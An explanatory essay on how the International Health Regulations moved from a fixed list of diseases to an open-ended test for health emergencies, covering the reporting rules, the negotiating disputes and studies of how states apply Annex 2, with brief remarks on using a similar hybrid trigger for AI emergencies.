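# The International Health Regulations since 2005: how an open-ended definition of emergency works, and how one might work for AI

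## From a list of six diseases to any health emergency, 1951 to 2007

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding rules that require states to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) and to limit their own defences, such as border closures and import bans. WHO is the United Nations' health agency, which began work in 1948 and now includes nearly every country. Delegates of its member states meet once a year as the World Health Assembly to set policy and adopt rules, and a Director-General runs the organisation. Since their revision in 2005, the Regulations have applied to any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever its cause. Before that, they applied only to a list of diseases, six at first and three by the end.

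The Regulations bind every WHO member state that does not reject them, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Fidler explained in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (2005) that WHO's Constitution lets the Assembly adopt regulations on these terms against the international spread of disease. A state that ignores the rules breaks international law, but being bound does not mean it can be forced to comply. Cash and Narasimhan point out in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* that WHO had no powers of enforcement under the old rules and relied on persuasion.

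### The list and the bargain behind it

Cholera epidemics swept Europe between 1830 and 1847, and each country responded with its own quarantine, causing delays that cost merchants money. In 1851 European states met in Paris to look for common rules, and from the 1890s they adopted a series of conventions. Fidler finds the same bargain in all of them. Each state would tell the others when certain diseases broke out on its territory, and the others would limit their restrictions on its ships, goods and travellers to what science and public health could justify. Trade strongly influenced which diseases the conventions covered. The main convention covered cholera, plague and yellow fever, which reached Europe and North America from elsewhere, before it added smallpox and typhus, long common in Europe, in 1926.

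In 1951 the World Health Assembly replaced twelve of these agreements with a single text, the *International Sanitary Regulations*, which the British government printed in 1962. The Regulations named six "quarantinable diseases": plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. A national health administration had to telegraph WHO within 24 hours of learning that part of its territory had become infected, and WHO passed the news on to all the other health administrations. An area generally counted as infected with one of the first four diseases after two cases that stemmed from an imported one, or a single case that stemmed from a local one. For typhus and relapsing fever, it took an epidemic. For most of the six, the area counted as clean again once twice the disease's incubation period had passed since the last patient died, recovered or went into isolation. Under Article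 23, the measures in the text, which had a chapter for each disease, were the most that a state could require of international traffic.

The rules could be this precise because they covered only the listed diseases. The drafters knew those diseases, so they could decide in advance what triggered a report, how long the alert lasted and how far other states could go in response. Nobody had to judge whether an outbreak was serious enough to matter to other countries.

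The Assembly renamed the rules the International Health Regulations in 1969. It had the power to update the list, but the list only shrank. The Assembly removed typhus and relapsing fever, and in 1981 it removed smallpox, which a WHO campaign had eradicated. That left cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same three diseases the delegates in Paris had discussed 130 years earlier.

### Diseases outside the list

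Fidler quotes an expert who in 1974 dismissed the listed diseases as "the pestilential diseases of the past". Rich countries had lost interest by then, because clean water, vaccines and antibiotics had done far more for them than any quarantine treaty. After 1981 new infections appeared and old ones returned, but the Regulations covered almost none of them.

AIDS is the clearest case, because states had no duty to report it to WHO. Officials considered adding it to the list but decided against it because they doubted that a longer list would do much against the epidemic, knew that states were failing to report the diseases already listed, and came to prefer human rights law as a tool. Meanwhile, some governments began to demand AIDS-free certificates from travellers. WHO replied that the Regulations allowed only the health documents they mentioned. Most governments ignored this argument,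 and Fidler thinks it was a poor one because it would also have prohibited a scientifically sound certificate for any new disease.

The Assembly had an opt-out procedure for updates such as adding new diseases to the list, but it added none from 1951 to 1995. WHO's legal counsel, Claude-Henri Vignes, wrote in 1989 that binding regulations could not come quickly enough to meet an immediate health need, and that nobody seriously thought of lengthening the list. Even if the Assembly had added diseases, the list would always have lagged behind, because states would have amended it only after each unexpected disease appeared.

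### Listed diseases that states hid

The second failure was that governments routinely broke their duty to report the diseases that were on the list, and WHO could act only on what the affected government chose to tell it. When cholera broke out in Guinea in 1970, the government did not notify WHO. The Director-General published the information anyway, and admitted that the Regulations gave him no support for doing so. According to Fidler, this was the only time WHO published news of a listed disease that the affected state had not supplied.

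A state could have good reason to keep an outbreak quiet, as two states that reported theirs found out. On 29 January 1991 Peru's health ministry received reports of a rise in stomach illness in Chancay, on the coast north of Lima, and a field team identified cholera. Within two weeks of the start of the outbreak, the European Community had boycotted all Peruvian fish. It later banned all imports from Peru, and other countries followed. Yet WHO and the United States' Centers for Disease Control and Prevention knew of no cholera outbreak caused by imported food. Cash and Narasimhan estimate Peru's trade losses in 1991 at more than US$770 million, and its tourism losses at another US$150 million. Such totals are rough. By 10 April the Los Angeles Times (1991) had counted less than US$9 million in lost exports across eight products, while *WHO announces global plan for cholera control* reports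 WHO's fear that the cost for the year could reach US$1 billion, including health care and lost economic activity.

On 20 September 1994, a hospital in Surat, in western India, admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia, and two of them died within a day. Officials announced plague at once instead of waiting a week for laboratory results. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. India notified WHO, examined departing travellers with suspicious symptoms and fumigated cargo. WHO asked other states not to restrict trade or travel, but countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean stopped flights, Bangladesh halted traffic at the border, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods. Most reports put India's losses at more than US$2 billion, though WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), a paper on the planned revision of the Regulations, gives US$1.7 billion.

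The official count was 876 plague cases and 52 deaths. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat and no spread within India's major cities, and a later Indian report concluded that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard. Cash and Narasimhan note that Peru and Viet Nam had more confirmed plague cases than India in those years but faced no restrictions. They predicted that other governments would respond by reporting less, though their two case studies give stronger evidence that countries suffered for reporting outbreaks than that countries concealed them.

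The old Regulations already covered both cholera and plague and limited the measures other states could take in response, but states exceeded those limits without penalty. A broader definition of what to report would not have helped Peru or India, and might have exposed more countries to the same treatment. WHO seems to have understood this. Its 2002 paper names the short list of diseases as only one of five constraints of the old Regulations. The others are dependence on notification by the affected country, the lack of a mechanism for working with that country, the lack of incentives to comply, and WHO's inability to prescribe measures that fit a particular risk.

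### The revision stalls, 1995 to 2003

On 12 May 1995 the Assembly asked the Director-General to revise the Regulations. WHO first tried to improve the list. Its draft of January 1998 replaced named diseases with syndromes, groups of symptoms such as acute haemorrhagic fever or acute respiratory syndrome, which a doctor can report before anyone has identified the cause. A trial went badly, and by February 2001 WHO had concluded that syndromes were hard to report in the field. It had also concluded that they could not be matched to preset control measures, because a respiratory syndrome, for example, can have many causes, and no single rule for ships or passengers fits them all.

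WHO then gave up the list as the basis of the system. States would instead report any health event that was urgent and of international concern, using a decision tree to recognise one. Under the draft in the 2002 paper, they would consider how serious and unexpected the event was, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it might lead other countries to impose restrictions. WHO argued there that "any disease list could become obsolete the day after it was printed". It added that a listed disease does not always threaten other countries, since much depends on where it occurs, how many people have it and how fast it spreads. A list can therefore also lead to unnecessary reports. From 2001 the plans covered chemical and nuclear risks as well as infectious disease.

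The paper proposed using both pressure and reward to discourage concealment. WHO would use information from sources other than governments, and states would have to answer its questions about it. A government that came forward early could do so in confidence, and WHO's public advice would later help protect it from excessive bans. If a government kept quiet, it would have to deal with its neighbours without WHO's support when the news got out.

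However, the open approach meant giving up the 1951 ceilings along with the list, because drafters cannot set maximum measures for diseases they do not know. The 1998 draft had offered a substitute, an arbitration committee that could issue binding rulings on unjustified trade and travel restrictions. That proposal soon failed, so WHO would only be able to make non-binding recommendations about the kind of restrictions that had hurt Peru and India.

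The target date for completing the revision slipped from 1998 to 1999, then to 2000, 2003 and 2004. Fidler blames the difficulty of rebuilding a framework almost 150 years old and the time WHO spent checking the wider scope against world trade law. He also suspects that the success of WHO's informal alert network reduced the pressure to finish. WHO had run the network since 1997. In 2000 it became the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which drew on media, laboratories and non-governmental groups as well as governments. Between January 1998 and March 2002 the network identified and investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. The Regulations did not authorise WHO to gather information from sources other than governments, or on diseases outside the list. WHO officials sometimes claimed that they did, but Fidler says this was wrong in law.

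### SARS and the final text

In 2003 severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new disease, broke out in China and elsewhere. The Regulations did not apply to it, so governments had no duty under them to report cases, and WHO had no authority under them to look for cases or tell states what to do. WHO nevertheless collected reports from non-governmental sources and issued recommendations on managing the outbreak. It could cite only its general power to advise under its Constitution as authority for the recommendations.

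Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point" of the revision. By 2003 the drafts already contained the open-ended scope, the use of unofficial sources and WHO's power to issue recommendations. Delegates had discussed the threat of an unlisted disease in the abstract for eight years, and SARS gave them a real case. Before they had to vote on the proposed powers, they also saw them used in a response that ended with the outbreak contained. A government that feared a stronger WHO could now weigh that fear against the danger of having no rules for such a disease. In May 2003 the Assembly endorsed WHO's handling of the outbreak and called for the revision to be completed.

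The dates support his account. WHO circulated the first complete draft in January 2004, and that November more than 500 delegates from over 150 states met to negotiate. Avian influenza in Asia added to the urgency in 2004, so SARS was not the only cause. States still disagreed on several points. The United States wanted a duty to hand over information and samples after any suspected deliberate release of a biological, chemical or radiological agent, while Brazil and Iran wanted that clause removed. Critics of the clause feared that weapons politics would come to dominate WHO, a health agency. China and Taiwan disagreed over whether the rules would cover Taiwan. Negotiators needed two further sessions and reached agreement on 14 May 2005. The Assembly adopted the new Regulations on 23 May, and they entered into force on 15 June 2007.

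### The new system in outline

Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, describe how the system handles a health event, which may be a known disease or a cluster of unexplained deaths. Local health workers report the event to national officials, who have 48 hours to assess it using a flowchart called the decision instrument. If they find that it may amount to an international emergency, the state must report it to WHO within 24 hours. The flowchart still includes a short list of diseases that states must report without further analysis, even if there is only a single case: smallpox, polio, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza.

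WHO then assesses the event with the state. It can also start an assessment from a newspaper story or a report by a non-governmental group, in which case the state has 24 hours to respond to WHO's request for verification. If the event looks serious enough, the Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The declaration comes with temporary recommendations on matters such as travel, trade and the treatment of passengers, which states are legally free to disregard.

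## How the Regulations define disease, event and emergency

Whether an outbreak or accident can become a PHEIC depends on how Article 1 of the Regulations defines four terms: disease, event, public health risk, and PHEIC. Each definition builds on the ones before it. The first three are very broad, and most of the limits are in the fourth. The 2024 amendments added new terms to Article 1 but did not change these four.

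### From disease to emergency

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), the text that the Assembly adopted, defines a disease as any illness or medical condition that does or could do significant harm to people, "irrespective of origin or source". A disease need not be infectious or have a known cause. The definition covers poisoning, radiation sickness and unexplained fevers, whether they arise naturally, by accident or through an attack.

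The Regulations define an event as a "manifestation of disease", such as a patient with symptoms, or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". The second half covers incidents that have not yet harmed anyone. If a laboratory loses a vial of a dangerous virus, the loss is an event even if nobody falls ill.

A public health risk is the likelihood of an event that could harm the health of a population. The definition places "an emphasis" on events that may spread internationally or that may pose "a serious and direct danger". This emphasis is not a requirement, so an event that stays inside one country can still pose a public health risk.

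A PHEIC is "an extraordinary event" that must both "constitute a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and "potentially require a coordinated international response". An event that meets these conditions becomes a PHEIC only if the Director-General formally decides that it is one, under Article 12. Read literally, the definition is a little odd, because it requires an event to constitute a risk, which is itself the likelihood of an event. The sensible reading is that something has happened in one country that makes harm in other countries likely.

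Fidler describes the four terms as concentric circles that give the Regulations breadth and focus. The image fits the PHEIC, which is the narrowest of the four, but it fits disease and event less well because an event can occur without any disease.

WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), the draft that the chair of the negotiations circulated on 24 January 2005, set a higher bar for a PHEIC than the final text does. It required a "public health threat" to other states, meaning "a serious and direct danger to the health of human populations". A "public health risk" was only an event with some probability of spreading disease internationally. The chair bracketed both definitions for further discussion and noted that the sources consulted showed no substantial difference between the two words. Negotiators then dropped "threat" and moved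 its meaning into the definition of risk, as one of two kinds of event to emphasise. Under the final text, a likelihood of harm to people in other states is therefore enough, even if the danger is not serious and direct.

### What the wording excludes

Article 1 does not define "extraordinary". The word ordinarily describes how unusual an event is, which the number of deaths alone does not determine. Seasonal influenza, for example, kills many people but comes every year. The flowchart in Annex 2 gives national officials some help, since one of its questions is whether an event is unusual or unexpected.

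Article 2 sets the purpose and scope of the Regulations as dealing with "the international spread of disease", so that phrase limits the whole system as well as the definition of a PHEIC. Article 2 also requires states and WHO to keep their responses "commensurate with and restricted to public health risks" and to avoid unnecessary interference with traffic and trade. "Commensurate" limits the size of a response, so a government that finds poison in one brand of rice could not justify banning all food from the exporting country. The response must also be "restricted to" public health risks in its purpose, so the government may not use the poisoned rice as an excuse to protect its own farmers.

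The January draft required only that responses be commensurate. Negotiators added "restricted to" and stated in the definition of a health measure that it "does not include law enforcement or security measures". These general principles partly replaced the 1951 rules, which fixed the maximum measures for each disease. The principles are much harder to apply because two governments can disagree about what response to the same shipment is commensurate.

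### Whether a poison can "spread"

People usually say that a disease spreads when one patient infects another. On that reading, illness from a toxin or radiation would count as a disease and an event, but it could never become a PHEIC, because it does not pass from person to person. The alternative reading is that a disease spreads internationally when its cause crosses a border and people on the other side fall ill or may fall ill.

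Other parts of the Regulations support the wider reading:

- Article 9 requires states to tell WHO about evidence of certain risks abroad that may cause "international disease spread". It lists the forms this can take: human cases, vectors such as insects, and "goods that are contaminated".
- Article 11 refers to the "international spread of the infection or contamination", and Article 1 defines contamination as the presence of "an infectious or toxic agent or matter" on a body, a product or another object.
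- Under Article 6, WHO must pass a notification on to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters, if the event falls within that agency's competence. This duty would make little sense if nuclear accidents fell outside the system.

The 2024 amendments also suggest that a PHEIC need not involve a communicable disease. They created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, for a PHEIC that is "caused by a communicable disease" and meets further conditions. The quoted words would be redundant if every PHEIC had to involve such a disease.

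The wider reading is therefore better, although it leaves some doubt about radiation. The definition of contamination does not mention radioactivity. Radioactive dust on food or on a truck fits the words "toxic agent or matter" well enough, but a cloud of radioactive gas drifting over a border is not a patient, a vector or a contaminated product.

### The dispute over chemical, radiological and deliberate releases

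The wording is vague on these points partly because the negotiators disagreed about them. WHO consulted states on the first full draft in all six of its regions between March and July 2004. According to Fidler, the states agreed that the Regulations should cover events of biological or unknown origin, but wanted more discussion before adding chemical, radiological or deliberate ones.

States objected to including chemical and radiological accidents because other bodies already dealt with them. The IAEA handled nuclear accidents, for example, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe handled industrial ones. States feared that WHO would duplicate this work or that its rules would conflict with existing treaties. WHO replied that people's symptoms are often the first sign of a chemical or radiological release, sometimes before anyone knows the cause. If the Regulations covered only illnesses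 already traced to an infectious agent, WHO would be slower to assess the others. It added that the existing treaties were not comprehensive and did not always deal adequately with health effects.

This is a strong argument for wide coverage at the start of an event, when a doctor may see only a ward full of patients with the same unexplained symptoms. It is weaker once investigators have found the cause, for example a leaking reactor, because specialists elsewhere may then be better placed to lead. WHO commissioned a legal study of possible conflicts, which found few. Fidler was its main author, so he is partly describing his own work here. WHO then revised the conflicting provisions and added duties to cooperate with other organisations, and member states accepted the wider scope.

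States disagreed more over deliberate releases. The drafts of January and September 2004 each had a separate article on them, numbered 45 in the later draft. It contained the duty to hand over information, materials and samples, a duty that the United States wanted and Brazil and Iran opposed.

Opponents grew more nervous in December 2004, when a panel set up by the UN Secretary-General recommended that WHO's Director-General keep the Security Council informed during any suspicious or overwhelming outbreak. Graham Pearson, writing about biological weapons policy, warned that this was dangerous because WHO depends on a reputation for political neutrality. Governments have a reason to withhold reports of sick patients if they expect those reports to reach the Security Council.

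In early 2005, ten South American states opposed Article 45 on different grounds. They wrote that it had no specific justification because the Regulations would cover a deliberate release anyway if it posed an international health risk. They did not claim that deliberate releases should be exempt.

In May the negotiators deleted Article 45 and every mention of intentional releases, and put a more neutral duty in Article 7. If a state has evidence of "an unexpected or unusual public health event" that may constitute a PHEIC, "irrespective of origin or source", it must give WHO all relevant public health information. Article 7 does not mention materials or samples, so the United States lost that part of its proposal. Fidler finds it unclear how this duty differs from the ordinary duty to notify in Article 6, which applies in full to the same events. In practice, Article 7 mainly confirms that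 a state cannot withhold information about an event because of its origin.

Negotiators changed the definition of disease in a similar way. In WHO's January draft, the entire definition was in brackets and covered harm from "biological, chemical or radionuclear sources". The final version replaces those words, which had caused the dispute, with "irrespective of origin or source". The new wording covers at least as much, and arguably more, since it also includes illnesses whose source nobody has identified and those with a physical cause, such as extreme heat.

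### The United States' understanding and Iran's objection

The United States put its reading of the Regulations on record in a statement on the day the Assembly adopted them, and later in a formal "understanding" filed with its acceptance. An understanding sets out how a state interprets a text, whereas a reservation excludes or changes part of it. In its understanding, the United States said that states had accepted a duty to notify WHO of potential PHEICs whether they involved the "natural, accidental or deliberate release of biological, chemical or radionuclear materials".

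Iran objected after WHO circulated the filing in January 2007. It argued that most of the negotiating states had "categorically rejected" putting this interpretation into the Regulations, because they wanted to avoid confusion about their obligations and overlap with other international bodies. Iran added that it did not consider the understanding legally binding. The European Union's declaration in response to the American filing dealt only with a separate reservation about the division of powers between the US federal and state governments.

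Iran was right that the negotiators removed the explicit words, but this does not show that they excluded deliberate releases. The general definition of disease covers an illness whatever its source, and the South American states had opposed the explicit article because they believed the general rules were enough. Fidler concludes that the American statement of May 2005 was accurate. In its *International Health Regulations (2005)*, the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional body for the Americas, has since described the scope in almost the same words as the understanding.

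The compromise did restrict what WHO may do about an attack. Fidler points out that WHO has only public health tasks, such as helping to identify the agent or contain the harm, and does not have to decide whether a state has broken a weapons treaty. The Security Council can still take up the same event, and the UN Charter requires states to comply with its decisions.

### Four events put through the definitions

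Four invented cases show which words in the definitions exclude some cases. In the first, doctors find a new strain of influenza that passes between people. In the second, someone poisons a batch of cough medicine, which the manufacturer has already sold to three other countries. In the third, a reactor accident releases radioactive material. In the fourth, obesity rises steadily over twenty years.

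| Test | New influenza | Poisoned medicine | Reactor accident | Rising obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Event | Yes | Yes, before anyone takes it | Yes, before anyone falls ill | Probably |
| Extraordinary | Yes | Very likely | Yes | No |
| Risk to other states through international spread | Yes | Yes, through contaminated goods | Only if the contamination can cross a border | No, on any normal reading |
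| May need a coordinated response | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |

The influenza strain meets every criterion. It would count as an event even earlier if a veterinary laboratory found it in poultry and saw that it could infect people, because the finding would reveal a potential for disease. People could disagree about whether it was extraordinary at that point.

The poisoned medicine qualifies as a disease because the poison can cause serious illness, even though someone added it on purpose. It would not qualify as an emergency if the manufacturer had sold the whole batch at home and nobody had carried any abroad, because there would be no risk to other states. It might also not qualify if the manufacturer knew where every bottle was and each importing country could withdraw its own stock. But the definition requires only that an event *potentially* need a coordinated response, and officials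 will rarely know on the first day that they have found every bottle.

The reactor accident is harder to classify. Radiation sickness is a disease, and the release is an event as soon as it happens. If all the radioactive material stays near the plant, the accident may be a national disaster without being a PHEIC. Contaminated milk for export or travellers with radioactive dust on their clothes would bring it within the definition. If airborne material were the only danger to a neighbouring country, the Director-General would have to rely on the broadest reading of "international spread of disease".

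Obesity would not count as an emergency under the Regulations, though it arguably meets much of the definition. It is a medical condition that can do significant harm, and a rising number of patients is arguably a manifestation of disease. Governments might also benefit from a coordinated response, for example on food marketing. But a slow, familiar trend is not extraordinary, and one country's obesity does not endanger people elsewhere through the spread of disease. If trade in unhealthy food counted as spread, almost any habit that crosses borders would qualify. For tobacco, a comparable problem, WHO started work on a separate treaty around the time it began revising the Regulations.

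### Breadth and the lack of a stopping point

Fidler begins his argument for the open definitions with the failure of the list. A general test catches dangers that nobody has foreseen, and he considers it more appropriate and legitimate than a list from a public health perspective. SARS supports his argument, because under the new definitions it would have counted as a disease and an event from the first cluster of cases, without any amendment to the Regulations.

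One objection is that these terms have no clear limit. A disease is something that *could* do harm, an event may create only a *potential* for disease, and a risk is the *likelihood* of an event that *may* affect health. Under these definitions, a flood, a war or a broken sewage plant counts as an event. The definition of a PHEIC sets firmer limits, but whether an event is "extraordinary" is a matter of judgement, and it is not always clear what counts as "spread".

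The objection is right about the wording of the first three terms, but it matters less in practice. A flood counts as an event, but a state must notify WHO only if the flood may constitute a PHEIC, and even then Article 2 limits the response. The wide definition of event also lets WHO collect information about something before anyone knows how serious it is.

The objection has more force against the definition of a PHEIC, because a state's duty to report depends on it. A government that hid a case of cholera clearly broke the old rules. Under the new ones, it can say that it considered the outbreak ordinary, or unlikely to reach other countries, and its critics have to show that this judgement was unreasonable. This loss of certainty is probably worth accepting, since states often ignored the old duty even though it was clear, and the old rules gave no protection against diseases that were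 not on their list.

In a reservation to the 2005 Regulations, India declared that it would treat yellow fever as a PHEIC disease without applying the general test to each outbreak, and would continue its existing quarantine and vaccination rules. The European Union replied that making the disease notifiable "should not trigger disproportionate control measures".

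## How states decide which events to report

A state has to decide whether to report an event before anyone knows if it will become a PHEIC. Article 6 therefore requires a state to notify WHO of every event on its territory that *may* constitute one. To decide which events qualify, officials in different countries work through the same questions, set out in the decision instrument in Annex 2.

### Two lists and a general test

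The flowchart starts with three boxes, and officials choose the one that fits the event. The first box lists smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza. A single case of any of these is enough to require notification. When the influenza subtype H7N9 first infected people in China in 2013, this rule led to more than 30 official notifications, sometimes several in a day.

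The second box lists diseases that officials must always assess but need not always report. In the Council of the EU's reprint with the 2024 amendments, the list contains cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg, and diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue. The three diseases left on the old list in 1981 are all in this box, though plague is included only in its pneumonic form. A single case of cholera therefore no longer automatically obliges a state to report.

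According to WHO's *ihr brief 2*, a state reports a disease in the second box only if the event passes the general test. This condition is easy to miss. Even *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012), which evaluated Annex 2 on WHO's behalf, described the diseases in both boxes as automatically notifiable.

The third box covers any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. Cambodia once reported an unexplained illness that was killing children, which later turned out to be hand, foot and mouth disease. Under a closed list, the country would have had no duty to report the illness, either before or after someone identified it.

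The 2005 revision thus kept a short, closed list of diseases that states must always report, alongside a general test for all other events. The drafters of an AI emergency regime could use the same combination, called a hybrid trigger. Annex 2 requires states to report any case of the four listed diseases because such a case is "unusual or unexpected and may have serious public health impact", and these are two of the four questions in the general test. The drafters in effect answered both questions in advance, so that officials would not spend days debating whether a case of smallpox was serious.

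An outdated list also does less harm in a hybrid trigger. COVID-19 is not among the four diseases, even after the 2024 amendments, but a state must still report an outbreak of a new coronavirus if the outbreak passes the general test.

### The four questions

For events in the second and third boxes, officials answer four main questions. Annex 2 divides these into eleven smaller questions, and a "yes" to any of them is enough for a "yes" to its main question.

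| Main question | What counts as a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases or deaths for the place, time or population; potential for a high impact; or a need for outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, unusually severe cases or an odd season or place; or a disease that the state had eliminated or never reported |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A link to similar events abroad; or any factor that points to movement across a border, such as a patient who recently travelled |
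| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events in the past; a suspect product that has crossed a border; an international gathering or tourist area nearby; or enquiries from foreign officials or international media |

A state must report an event if it answers "yes" to at least two of the four main questions, as it does in eleven of the sixteen possible combinations of answers. An event that is both serious and unusual qualifies even if there is no sign that it will spread abroad. An event can also qualify without being serious. For example, a state would have to report a mild but unfamiliar rash at a beach resort once foreign journalists had asked about it.

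The fourth question is the oddest because it concerns the risk that other governments will restrict travel or trade, rather than the disease itself. It makes a report more likely when the reporting state has most to lose, such as when a food it exports is contaminated. The question is included because WHO can advise other states against excessive bans only if it knows about the event, and governments had been quick to impose such bans on Peru and India.

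### The time limits

Each state must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that sends the state's reports. Local health workers must pass essential information upwards immediately. The state then has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 hours to notify WHO, so a report can take three days from when the news reaches the capital.

These limits leave room for delay. The 24 hours start only when officials have finished their assessment, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. The 48-hour limit is part of an ability that Annex 1 requires each state to develop, not part of the duty to notify. No deadline applies to the time between the first patient falling ill and a doctor noticing something strange.

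After notifying, the state must keep sending WHO timely and accurate details, including laboratory results and numbers of deaths where possible. If officials know too little to answer the four questions, they can use Article 8 to tell WHO what they have and ask for advice less formally. Under the 2005 text, a state "may" do this. Since the 2024 amendments, it "should" do so in a timely manner, which is firmer but still weaker than a duty.

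### Unofficial reports and uncooperative states

Article 9 lets WHO use unofficial reports, but WHO must assess a report and raise it with the state concerned before acting on it. Under Article 10, the state must give at least an initial reply and hand over the public health information it has within 24 hours. WHO must also offer to help assess the event, but it cannot send a team without the state's consent.

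If the state turns down the offer, WHO can tell other states what it knows. Under the 2005 text, WHO "may" do so when the size of the risk justifies it. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should". In both versions, WHO must take the state's views into account while urging it to cooperate.

Article 11 gives governments a reason to report an event before the press does. WHO may not make the contents of a notification or consultation generally available to other states until the Director-General has declared a PHEIC, WHO has confirmed international spread, local control is likely to fail, or the traffic involved calls for immediate international measures. This protection does not mention unofficial reports, so a government that waits for a newspaper to break the story has less control over what other countries learn.

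People who make unofficial reports have less protection. WHO may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified", so a doctor who contacts WHO without the government's permission risks being identified.

WHO first posts an event on a site for governments and may then publish it in its Disease Outbreak News. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* lists what WHO considers before publishing, including whether the event is already public knowledge and whether people need an authoritative account. WHO published 2,789 Disease Outbreak News reports from 1996 to December 2019, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*.

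### Whether officials reach the same answer

The general test is useful only if officials in different countries apply it in roughly the same way. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) tested whether they do. The researchers invited 193 focal points to assess ten short fictitious events, and 142 did so between November 2009 and January 2010. Seven public health experts assessed the same events, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of them gave it.

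For six of the events, between 76 and 91 per cent of the focal points agreed that a state should notify WHO. On the other four they were close to evenly split, with 54 to 60 per cent choosing the most common answer. The typical focal point recognised four of the five events that the experts would have reported, but only two of the four that they would not. (The experts could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals.)

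Officials agreed most readily on obvious cases, such as heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water. They disagreed over a moderate rise in dengue, because Annex 2 gives no number at which a rise becomes serious. The question about international spread was especially hard to agree on. Most focal points would have reported a SARS-like pneumonia that had killed health workers, but they were divided on whether it carried a significant risk of spreading abroad. They could still reach the same decision because Annex 2 requires a report when the answer to any two of its four questions is yes.

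At least once, 64 per cent of the focal points departed from the rule, either by declining to report an event that they found met two criteria or by reporting one that they found met fewer. If they had all applied the rule mechanically, they would have caught hardly any more of the events that mattered and would have raised more false alarms. At least 9 per cent of respondents did not answer that a case of wild polio was notifiable, although it is on the short list of diseases that a state must always report. The survey may have misled some of them by making them go through the four questions for this case too.

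In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), an investigator applied Annex 2 to 175 past outbreaks and other infectious disease events, using only information available at the time. Three experts, who did not know the results, then judged with hindsight that 46 of the events had been of international concern. Annex 2 had flagged 44 of those, but also 80 of the other 129, so nearly two thirds of the reports would have been false alarms. The investigator's answers matched the experts' only half the time on seriousness, compared with 96 per cent of the time on travel and trade restrictions.

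Both studies find that the instrument misses few events that states should report but flags too many that they need not. Over-reporting is the safer error, since a needless report takes up some WHO staff time, while a missed one may lose WHO the chance to contain an outbreak. The false alarms would become a problem if states reported far more often than they do. But neither study measures how governments behave under pressure. Haustein's respondents had nothing to lose by reporting an invented outbreak, and Edelstein's investigator did not need a minister's approval.

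### Why reports arrive late

In practice, however, focal points were not yet a major source of early information, according to a WHO audit cited by Haustein and colleagues. Since the officials could recognise reportable events on paper, the researchers suspected that the causes were weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and politics.

In a survey of focal points by Anema and colleagues, 89 per cent of respondents thought the 24-hour limit reasonable, but 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. Focal points also depended on other ministries for information. Of 133 focal points, 126 had access to data on new influenza subtypes and only 38 to data on radiological or nuclear spills.

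*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) questioned 121 focal points in October and November 2019, just before the first reports from Wuhan. Some 28 per cent said they usually took 48 to 72 hours to notify WHO after deciding that an event was notifiable, at least twice the legal limit of 24 hours. Another 69 per cent said they took 24 to 48 hours, so many of them probably missed the limit too. More than half said that worry about what WHO would do with the information could affect how promptly they reported. Four in ten cited damage to their country's image, and about as many cited a lack of authority to notify. Because the officials were describing their own conduct, they are more likely to have understated the delays than exaggerated them.

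Studies of outbreaks give a mixed picture of how quickly countries report them. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* found that between 2017 and 2019 countries detected outbreaks faster but took longer to notify them. Reporting inside countries is often quick. In *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, a later study of the same region, officials passed news of most outbreaks to the next level within a day, though polio took a median of 12 days. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, which covers 41 events in five countries from 2018 to 2022, officials met a one-day target for notification in nine of eleven outbreaks of haemorrhagic fever, but in only six of ten outbreaks of diseases such as measles and polio. The last two results don't cover the final step from a capital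 to WHO, where a government's fear of trade bans matters most.

### The first reports from Wuhan

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, saw patients with pneumonia whose cause standard tests could not identify. One of the doctors, Zhang Jixian, alerted local health officials on 27 December. On 30 December a commercial laboratory reported that a patient had the SARS coronavirus, and doctors shared the report online. The same day, the city's health commission sent hospitals two internal notices about the pneumonia, and both leaked. On 31 December the commission publicly reported 27 patients, seven of them seriously ill.

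WHO's office in China found the statement on the commission's website, and WHO's monitoring system picked up the news from ProMED, an online alert service for outbreaks. WHO's first public notice implied that China had informed the office, but WHO corrected this in a later chronology. WHO had learned of the outbreak through the unofficial route in Article 9, not from a notification.

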